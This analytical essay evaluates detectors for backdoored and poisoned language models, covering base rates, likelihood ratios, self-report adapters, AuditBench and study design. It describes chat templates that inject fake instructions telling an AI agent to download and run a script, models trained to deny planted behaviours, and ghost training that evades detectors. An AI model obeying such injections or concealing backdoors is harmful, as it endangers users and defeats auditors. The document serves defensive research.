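*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the most complete scan for malicious models. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, or one in about 655,000. They had been downloaded 2,428 times. In the larger of the two campaigns, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program after the end of the model's data, which the software that loads the model does not read. The attacker then changed the chat template, a small program that assembles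 the model's input before each reply, so that the model would output requests for users to run the command that unpacks the hidden program.

To a user, the other campaign looks very much like a backdoor. When a message contains a certain phrase, the template inserts a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. But the attacker didn't train anything into the model, and Düzgün provides a tool that rebuilds a clean file with the weights unchanged. A test of what a model learned in fine-tuning could therefore correctly clear this model while the user was still in danger.

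Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) describes an earlier scan that had covered 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, about 3.7% of the repositories were flagged, some 24,000 times Düzgün's rate. The rate is so much higher mainly because Protect AI flags any file that could run code when someone loads it, whatever its author intended. Neither figure can be used as an estimate of how common backdoors are.

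The evidence on backdoors in the weights themselves consists of demonstrations. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* mentions PoisonGPT, a model altered to insert lies, which its makers uploaded to a public hub to show that it looked just like the real one. It also cites a finding that about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to install a backdoor. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed they could turn a model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its rarely active neurons. A Korean news report on that work, 송태섭's (2026) *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, adds that no real abuse of the technique had been observed. These results show that poisoning is feasible and takes fairly little effort, which is a reason not to assume a prevalence of zero, but they don't show how many people have done it.

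It is hard to see how anyone could count poisoned models. Fabricated citations are also rare, but a person can look up a suspicious reference and find that it doesn't exist. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at a large machine-learning conference (1.1%). Backdoors have no equivalent check. Yan and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether existing detectors can reliably identify backdoors in the wild, so a scan might find nothing only because the detector failed.

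How rare poisoned models are depends on what counts as poisoned. Microsoft notes that its scanner may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints, which let developers recognise their own models. A fingerprint fits the definition of a backdoor, but few auditors would reject a model for having one. Hidden fine-tuning, broadly defined, is probably far more common than deliberate sabotage.

The share of models that are poisoned is also unlikely to stay constant. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe three ways a backdoor can get in: an attacker uploads a poisoned model, an attacker poisons web pages that someone else trains on, or a user includes poisoned data by mistake. If poisoned web pages or a user's mistake put a backdoor in a popular base model, thousands of models derived from it could inherit the backdoor at once, and the prevalence could jump from almost nothing to several per cent.

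### Screening a repository and auditing one suspect

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed their weight-based method to screen thousands of public adapters, but their results are compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 6%. At that rate, screening 10,000 clean adapters would produce about 600 false alarms.

An auditor who questions one particular model can usually trust a positive result more, because something has already raised suspicion. Users may have reported strange answers, or the contractor who fine-tuned the model may have refused to hand over the training data. The table shows how much the starting probability matters for the invented test and for Bulut's detector, which has a likelihood ratio of about 39.

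| Probability of poisoning before the test | After a flag from the invented test | After a flag from Bulut's detector | After a pass from the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.5% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 81% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 97% | 18% |

If a model has a 1 in 10 chance of being poisoned before testing, a flag from even the invented test raises that chance to about one half, and a pass cuts the original chance by roughly three-quarters. The test can therefore be worth running on a single suspect model, even though it would produce an overwhelming number of false alarms across a repository where poisoned models are rare.

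This argument's weakness is that the starting probability is a judgement. No one has data on how often a contractor who withholds training data has poisoned the model, and two reasonable auditors' estimates could differ by a factor of ten. They can at least try several starting values and see whether their decision changes. In the table, an auditor who rejects any model with at least a 25% chance of being poisoned would reject one flagged by Bulut's detector if the starting probability were 1 in 100, but not if it were 1 in 1,000. It would then be worth debating which starting value is closer to the truth.

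### How many clean models a convincing study needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that a detector is good enough for screening at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. A modest target is even odds, meaning that a flagged model is as likely to be poisoned as not. At the 87.8% sensitivity that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured for fixed outputs, even odds require

false-positive rate = 0.878 × 1/999 ≈ 0.088%

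or fewer than nine false alarms in 10,000 clean models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the developer would have to test n clean models without a single false alarm, where (1 − 0.00088)ⁿ = 0.05. The answer is about 3,400 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13.

| Prevalence | Highest false-positive rate for even odds | Clean models needed, with no false alarms |
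|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.8% | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.89% | 340 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.088% | 3,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0088% | 34,000 |

One false alarm would raise the number of clean models required in the third row from 3,400 to about 5,400. Lower sensitivity would also raise it. A detector that found only half of the poisoned models would need a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which would take about 6,000 clean models to demonstrate.

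Making 3,400 models would cost only around $54 at Goel and colleagues' cost per model. But thousands of small models made with one recipe would be too similar, and varied models with 70 billion parameters would cost much more.

Downloading the models from a public repository would solve the problem of variety, but some of them might be poisoned. If 1 in 1,000 public models is poisoned, a random sample of 3,400 would contain three or four poisoned ones on average, with only a 3% chance of containing none. A very good detector would therefore probably flag something. The developer would then have to determine whether each flag was a false alarm or a poisoned model, and no reliable method exists for doing that.

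### Working back from flags to prevalence

Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, without knowing which individuals have it. If F is the share of people the test flags, then

F = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

because the flags consist of true alarms and false ones. Solving for the prevalence p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

p = (F + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

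In principle, someone could run a self-report test on a whole repository and use this formula to estimate the missing prevalence. In the example at the start of this section, the test flagged 1,007 of 10,000 models, so F is 10.07%. With the correct specificity of 90%, the formula gives 0.0007/0.70, or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence.

But if the researchers believe the specificity is 91%, the estimate becomes 0.0107/0.71, or 1.5%, which is fifteen times too high. If they believe it is 89%, the estimate is −1.3%, which is impossible. An error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the estimate this much because nearly all the flags are false alarms, and the formula estimates the few true ones by subtracting one large number from another.

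Sampling error would make the estimate unreliable even if the researchers knew the specificity exactly. The number of models flagged in a sample of 10,000 would have a standard deviation of about 30. That corresponds to 0.43 percentage points of prevalence, about four times the true prevalence. A larger sample would reduce this error, but the researchers would still have to measure the specificity. They would need to test more than 700,000 clean models to reduce the standard error from that measurement to half the true prevalence.

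The formula works well when the condition is common. If half the models were poisoned, the test would flag 45%, and using a specificity of 91% instead of 90% would change the estimate only from 50% to 50.7%. An auditor could therefore use the formula on a batch of models they already have strong reason to distrust, but couldn't use it to estimate how many models on Hugging Face are poisoned.

### A measured parallel from hijacked agents

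No study has run a self-report test on a population with a realistic share of poisoned models. The closest measurement comes from research on detecting hijacked AI agents. Prompt injections can hijack an agent, and several groups have built detectors that look for signs of this in the record of the agent's actions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

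They then tested several detectors themselves. One uses logistic regression to combine the tools an agent called with ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. Its AUC was 0.879. They set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new data, the detector caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the others. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, its precision (positive predictive value) is 0.076, so it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% are hijacked, its precision is 0.004.

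The precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from hijacked ones. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions in the test set, but their share in real use could be higher or lower.

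An auditor testing a single suspect model starts with a higher probability that it is poisoned, but the likelihood ratio from a study of typical clean models may be too high. A clean model that attracts suspicion is likely to be odd, perhaps with a harmless habit that users found strange, and odd clean models may produce more false positives than typical ones.

One detector, which counted words in the full text of each session, raised no false alerts on 825 harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. With that upper bound, at least 77% of its alerts would be real at a 2% attack rate, but the share could be as low as about 15% at a 0.1% attack rate. The detector had also learned mainly how the benchmark's creators generated the data. For instance, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions and only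 5% of attacked ones. On sessions from another benchmark, the detector's AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

A detector that was not trained on either benchmark transferred much better. It uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves a goal that the user didn't set, and it flags the session if any action does. On the other benchmark its AUC was 0.93, but it flagged 17.3% of the harmless sessions there. At a 2% attack rate, only 9.6% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks.

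A test can catch more cases without making a positive result more informative. When Kim and colleagues tested citation checkers, letting one language model search databases raised its detection rate from 83.7% to 96.7%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. The likelihood ratio stayed at about 2.0, so a flag was no stronger evidence than before.

### What mistakes cost

Meehl and Rosen's standard counts all mistakes equally. By that standard, nobody should use the invented test on the 10,000 models, because approving them all produces fewer mistakes. But approving a poisoned model may do far more harm than investigating a clean one. If it does, a test can be worth using even if nearly all its alarms are false.

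Suppose that an investigation costs I and always reveals whether a model is poisoned, and that approving a poisoned model costs M. If the probability of poisoning is P, an investigation is worthwhile when

P × M > I, or P > I / M

In the example, the auditor would investigate 1,007 flagged models to find 8 poisoned ones, or about 126 investigations for each. Looking through the unflagged models as well would take 8,993 more investigations to find the last 2, or about 4,500 each. The best policy therefore depends on how a miss compares with an investigation:

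| Cost of a miss | Best policy |
|---|---|
| less than 126 investigations | approve every model without testing |
| between 126 and 4,500 investigations | test every model and investigate the flagged ones |
| more than 4,500 investigations | investigate every model |

The test is useful only in the middle row, although that row covers a wide range. These figures leave out the cost of running the test, which is small for self-report once somebody has trained an adapter. They also optimistically assume a perfect investigation.

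The same reasoning applies to choosing the threshold for a self-report test, such as the number of suspicious answers needed for a flag. If a stricter threshold gives a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 99.5%, the auditor would investigate 54 models and find 4 poisoned ones. The more lenient threshold would find 4 more but require 953 more investigations, or about 238 for each additional poisoned model. If missing a poisoned model is as bad as having to do 200 investigations, the strict threshold is better, even though the lenient test would still be worth running if it were the only option. The auditor should lower the threshold only as long as the additional flags are worth investigating.

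So no threshold is right for everyone. A hospital and a hobbyist could run the same test on the same model and reasonably use different cut-offs. Psychiatrists have faced a similar question about the fixed rules in their diagnostic manual, and *Diagnostic Efficiency and DSM-III* argues that base rates and the value of each outcome matter in deciding when to adjust the manual's cut-offs. Researchers who publish a detector can report its sensitivity and specificity at many thresholds, so that users can choose one based on how much harm a false positive or a false negative would do them.

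If Axelsson is right about operators, each false alarm makes people less careful with the next alarm, so a very lenient threshold could find fewer poisoned models than a moderate one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that a detector is useless if everybody ignores its signals. An attacker could exploit this by uploading many harmless models designed to set off the detector.

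An auditor can also respond to a flag in several ways, each of which needs its own threshold. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says that a score from a detector of AI-generated images may be enough to prioritise a review "yet far too weak for a public accusation". A 0.8% chance of poisoning might justify a few hours of further testing before a bank installs a model, but it wouldn't justify telling the supplier's other customers that the model has a backdoor, because that accusation would be false more than 99% of the time.

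## Whether self-report adds anything to other detectors

An auditor can run several detectors on the same model, so self-report can be useful even if the others work better. It has to find poisoned models that they miss, or explain what they have found, without adding too many false alarms. Nobody has measured this directly. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that gave the same investigator different tools.

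### The closest thing to a head-to-head trial

Each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench appears in four models, because Sheshadri and colleagues combined two ways of instilling a behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it. To instil a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that show it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that behaves this way. In the second case, a system prompt then tells the model that it is PRISM-4.

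Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers collected prompts that drew out confessions and rewrote the answers without the confessions. They trained half the models with supervised fine-tuning on these rewritten answers and on conversations that show the planted behaviour. They trained the other half with KTO, which also penalises the original confessions and suppresses them more effectively.

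The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the suspect model, and the researchers gave it one additional tool at a time. Shenoy and colleagues report that it succeeded 59% of the time with their introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals.

The adapter's lead almost disappears when compared with the results that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their own tools. Their best tool reaches 58.0%, while conversation alone reaches 35.5%. In the best tool, a second language model writes many opening passages, and the suspect model continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The two papers may have used different versions of the tools. Each behaviour accounts for 1/14 of the total, or 7.1 percentage points, so even a six-point lead could come from a single behaviour.

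How the models were trained mattered more than most of the differences between tools. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had supervised training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had KTO training. The text-continuation tool scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents but 58.0% overall, which implies an average of about 31% on the other two groups. Another tool could have scored highest on a collection with fewer document-trained models.

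Both sets of results are probably a little optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and Shenoy and colleagues chose six categories of training behaviour because that mix performed best overall.

None of these percentages measures diagnostic accuracy, because every model tested has a behaviour to find and the agent gets ten guesses. An agent that always listed the same ten of the 14 behaviours, without examining the model, would score 10/14, or 71%, which is higher than any tool's overall rate. It would also wrongly attribute those ten behaviours to every clean model. The real agent can't do this because it doesn't know the list, but the scoring wouldn't penalise the strategy.

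The percentages also depend on how well the agent uses a tool. For example, one model hard-codes the answers to programming tests. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features found some related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis about a model but hard to think of the right one. An adapter's output is already a hypothesis in plain English, which may partly explain why adapters succeed.

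### The detectors side by side

The table leaves out success rates, because researchers tested nearly every detector on a different set of models.

| Detector | Access needed | Cost per model | What a positive result names | Poisoned / clean models tested | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: Shenoy and colleagues | weights | answers to a fixed set of questions, after a costly start | behaviour | 68 / no rate for clean models | invents behaviours from its training set |
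| Self-report: Kutsyk and Zieliński | weights, activations, fine-tuning data | up to 200 training steps, then answers | behaviour | 7 / 1 | invents behaviours, though less often |
| Self-report: Shen and colleagues | weights, fine-tuning data, knowledge of the attack's effect | two further rounds of training | trigger | 5 / 0 | settles on phrases that work but that nobody planted |
| Weights: Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | adapter, plus 500 labelled adapters | arithmetic on the weights | nothing beyond "poisoned" | 50 / 50 in each model family | may not recognise unfamiliar attacks |
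| Weights: Khilar | weights, base model, several clean fine-tuned models | arithmetic, after one scan of the base model | one token of the trigger | 50 / 6 | an attacker can train against the statistic |
| Weights: Bulut | weights, base model | a script and one reading by a language model | behaviour | 47 / 320 | may not work beyond one kind of backdoor |
| Behaviour: Bullwinkel and colleagues | weights | 510 outputs, then trials of candidates | working trigger | 47 / 13 | needs the right test for misbehaviour |
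| Behaviour: Hughes and colleagues | weights, knowledge of the misbehaviour | about 3.6 million trials | trigger, if it is on the list | 28 / controls without a verdict | random strings also work |
| Behaviour: Hasan and Hossain | prompts and answers only | up to 200 queries | planted output | 6 / 6 | seldom reaches an unusual trigger |

A detector's success rate can change a lot when other researchers test it. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on their own poisoned models, and both did worse than their original papers reported. One of them, ICLScan, tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. It detected none of the small Qwen models, 33% of the Phi-4-mini models and 42% of the Llama models, even when the examples contained the exact planted output.

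In that comparison, the other scanner, BAIT, may have run on a slightly different set of models. Its detection rates correspond to 12 of 13 Phi-4-mini models, 10 of 13 Llama models and 3 of 7 small Qwen models, but the study lists only 12, 12 and 6 poisoned models in those families.

### What a second flag is worth

Take two tests that each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and so a likelihood ratio of 8. Suppose their errors are independent. This means that among poisoned models, the first test's result says nothing about the second's, and the same is true among clean models. If 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned and both tests flag a model, the odds that it is poisoned are

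1/999 × 8 × 8 = 64/999

which is a probability of about 6%. If the second test only repeats whatever the first one found, its flag adds no information. The odds stay at 8/999, or 0.8%.

Real pairs of tests will usually fall somewhere in between. The general formula is

likelihood ratio of two flags = LR₁ × P(second flags | first flagged, poisoned) / P(second flags | first flagged, clean)

An auditor needs to know how often the second test flags clean models that the first test has already wrongly flagged, which is not quite what its published specificity measures. If it flags 30% of those models instead of the usual 10%, and still flags 80% of the poisoned ones, the combined likelihood ratio is 21 and the probability that a model flagged by both tests is poisoned is about 2%.

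An auditor also has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts.

| Rule | Sensitivity and specificity if errors are independent | If errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either test flags | 96% and 81% | 80% and 90% |
| Flag only if both tests flag | 64% and 99% | 80% and 90% |

Flagging a model when either test is positive suits someone who fears missing a poisoned model, while requiring both suits someone screening a large repository. When two independent tests disagree, the flag multiplies the odds that the model is poisoned by 8 and the pass multiplies them by 0.22, so the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.8.

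Researchers could measure how much the errors of self-report and another detector depend on each other by running both tests on the same models and counting how often they are wrong together. Suppose each test wrongly flags 10% of clean models. Out of 300 clean models, both tests should flag about 3 if their errors are independent and 30 if their errors are identical.

### Whether the errors would be shared

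A reporting adapter and a weight statistic seem likely to miss some of the same backdoors, because both depend on the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. If an attacker trains a backdoor only weakly, that change may be too small for either to detect.

The AuditBench results fit this worry, since some models seem to be hard for nearly every method. On models with KTO training, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success rate averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with tools for reading internals than with conversation alone, even though that training targets what a model confesses when asked about itself. On the hardest group, 9 of 12 tools lowered the success rate and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

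An attacker could also try to remove the traces that several detectors use. Hughes and colleagues tested "ghost" training, which penalises changes in the model's activations and outputs when the trigger is absent. In the two smallest models, backdoors that made the model write negatively still worked 79% to 93% of the time. Backdoors that stopped a model refusing harmful requests mostly failed to form, and worked about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without the penalty. A general question contains no trigger, so self-report relies on the kind of change that ghost training suppresses. Any detector that looks for unusual activations on ordinary prompts has the same problem.

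Other evidence suggests the errors would be partly independent. Khilar trained two backdoored models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and the weight statistic still identified a trigger token in both, so weaker training doesn't always hide a backdoor. An attacker who trains against the statistic can keep it from identifying the trigger, but that training wouldn't obviously stop the model from describing its behaviour. Training a model to deny a backdoor doesn't remove the backdoor from its weights.

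Different tools also succeeded on different AuditBench behaviours. Petri, one of the tools, runs many test conversations and gives the agent summaries of the 50 most worrying. With these summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for conversation alone. For the animal-welfare behaviour, its score fell from 60 to 37. Its overall success rate also fell, from 35.5% to 30.9%, partly because it relied on the summaries and questioned the suspect model about a third as often. An auditor using two methods may therefore do better to run them separately and compare the results than to give both to one investigator.

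All this evidence concerns misses, but shared false alarms matter more when poisoned models are rare. AuditBench can't measure shared false alarms because it has no clean models. A harmless but odd habit, such as steering every conversation towards a company's products, could easily set off both a reporting adapter and a weight statistic. Two detectors that use the same language model as a judge would also share its mistakes.

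### Trying out what the model reports

A report is more useful than a flag that a model is suspicious, because the auditor can test the report. Suppose an adapter generates a report that a model downplays medical emergencies. The auditor can write 50 prompts about emergencies, give them to both the suspect model and the trusted base model, and ask a judge to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the suspect model downplays 30 of the emergencies and the base model downplays 3, the auditor has evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect model's honesty about itself.

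Sheshadri and colleagues used much the same procedure to confirm that their planted models had learned their behaviours. One language model turned each description into 50 scenarios, and another scored the responses. Checking an adapter's five best predictions this way would take about 500 answers, counting both models. That is few enough for an auditor to tolerate several false reports for each true one. The adapter's tendency to invent behaviours therefore does less damage if auditors treat its reports as hypotheses rather than verdicts.

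Testing a reported trigger also requires a comparison with the model's behavior without it. The jailbreak model that Shen and colleagues studied complied with 14.5% of harmful requests even without its trigger. If an auditor added a useless phrase to ten such requests, there would be a 79% chance that the model complied with at least one, but less than a 1% chance that it complied with five or more. A sensible trial would also include random strings of the same length, because some models misbehave after almost any string.

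A recovered phrase can activate a backdoor without resembling the planted trigger. For one Llama model, Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered a string that activated the backdoor every time, although its similarity to the real trigger was only 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical.

Self-report and weight analysis could work well together because they tend to provide different information. An adapter may reveal what a model does but not when, while Khilar's method may return "ledger" without identifying the behaviour it triggers. An auditor with both could add phrases containing "ledger" to the start of prompts designed to elicit the reported behaviour. Testing candidate triggers this way could also make the weight method harder to evade. In all eight models trained against Khilar's statistic, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network that the method scanned. Reporting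 ten candidates instead of one would have included the trigger each time, and an auditor could then test all ten.

Failing to reproduce a reported behaviour doesn't show that the model lacks it, since the report may describe the behaviour correctly but misstate or omit the trigger. For example, the adapter revealed that Shenoy and colleagues' cipher models would comply with harmful requests, but an auditor who tried such requests in plain English would have seen normal refusals.

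Even a nearly correct trigger can fail to activate a backdoor. SHIP, one of the attacks that Shen and colleagues tested, requires the strings "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order. Its training data includes 2,000 examples in which only part of the trigger appears and the model refuses. A report that named three of the four strings would be very informative, but testing those three would probably not activate the backdoor. A short trial can also miss a rare behaviour. If the behaviour appears on 5% of suitable prompts, a trial of 20 prompts will miss it 36% of the time.

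Testing a model's self-report can change the estimated chance of poisoning much more when the test succeeds than when it fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flagged model has a 47% chance of being poisoned, and that the test succeeds for 40% of poisoned models and 1% of clean ones. Success raises the probability to 97%. Failure lowers it only to 35%, which is still far too high for most auditors to approve the model.

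### A study that would decide the matter

Medicine has standards for this kind of study. QUADAS-2, a tool for judging the quality of diagnostic accuracy studies, covers four areas: how investigators selected patients, how they ran and interpreted the test, how they determined who had the condition, and whether all patients received the same tests and stayed in the analysis. STARD 2015 lists 30 items that a published report of such a study should contain.

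To meet these standards with language models, investigators should first run every detector on every model. This paired testing removes differences between test sets and shows which models each detector misses. Investigators should also account for every model in the results. In the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, some runs of the rival scanners didn't finish within 24 hours. Under STARD, investigators should explain how they handled missing results like these. The explanation matters because an auditor with a deadline might reasonably treat an unfinished scan as a failure.

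The study would need many clean fine-tuned models, including ones with harmless habits, and more of them than it takes to estimate each detector's false-positive rate. If two independent detectors each wrongly flag 10% of clean models, they will both flag only 1%, so a study with 50 clean models would probably see one shared false alarm or none.

Researchers would fix the questions, judges and thresholds before anyone saw the test models. Khilar provides a useful precedent, because its published code lists what each outcome would mean, including those that would refute the method, before it displays the results.

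Blinding matters more for self-report than for a numerical statistic, because somebody has to interpret the answers. The interpreters, whether people or models, shouldn't know which suspects are poisoned or what behaviours were planted. Their instructions should allow them to report that they found nothing. A separate judge should compare any description with the truth only after the interpreters have recorded a verdict.

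Results would have to be reported separately for each type of model, because an overall average could be misleading. In the backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues built, the strongest backdoors against refusal worked 82% of the time in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model but only 22% in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Backdoors for negative writing reached 85% in that Qwen model and only 5% in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. If a detector finds no backdoor in the OLMo model, it may have missed one, or there may have been hardly any backdoor to detect. The collection also varies the trigger and the poisoning rate and includes matched clean controls, so it would be a good starting point.

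The main comparison should hold the number of false alarms constant. Suppose a weight detector finds 160 of 200 poisoned models and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 clean ones. Self-report finds 20 of the 40 poisoned models that the detector missed, but wrongly flags another 60 clean ones. Using both raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% and false alarms from 10 to 70. The models flagged only by self-report make up 10% of the poisoned models and 6% of the clean ones, so a flag from self-report alone has a likelihood ratio of just 1.7. The auditor could also have lowered the weight detector's threshold until it too produced 70 false alarms. If it then found more than 180 poisoned models, self-report would have added nothing to detection at that false-alarm rate.

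Self-report might still help auditors work out what a flagged model does. The study could measure this separately by giving auditors a fixed number of prompts and comparing how many planted behaviours they confirm with and without the model's self-reports.
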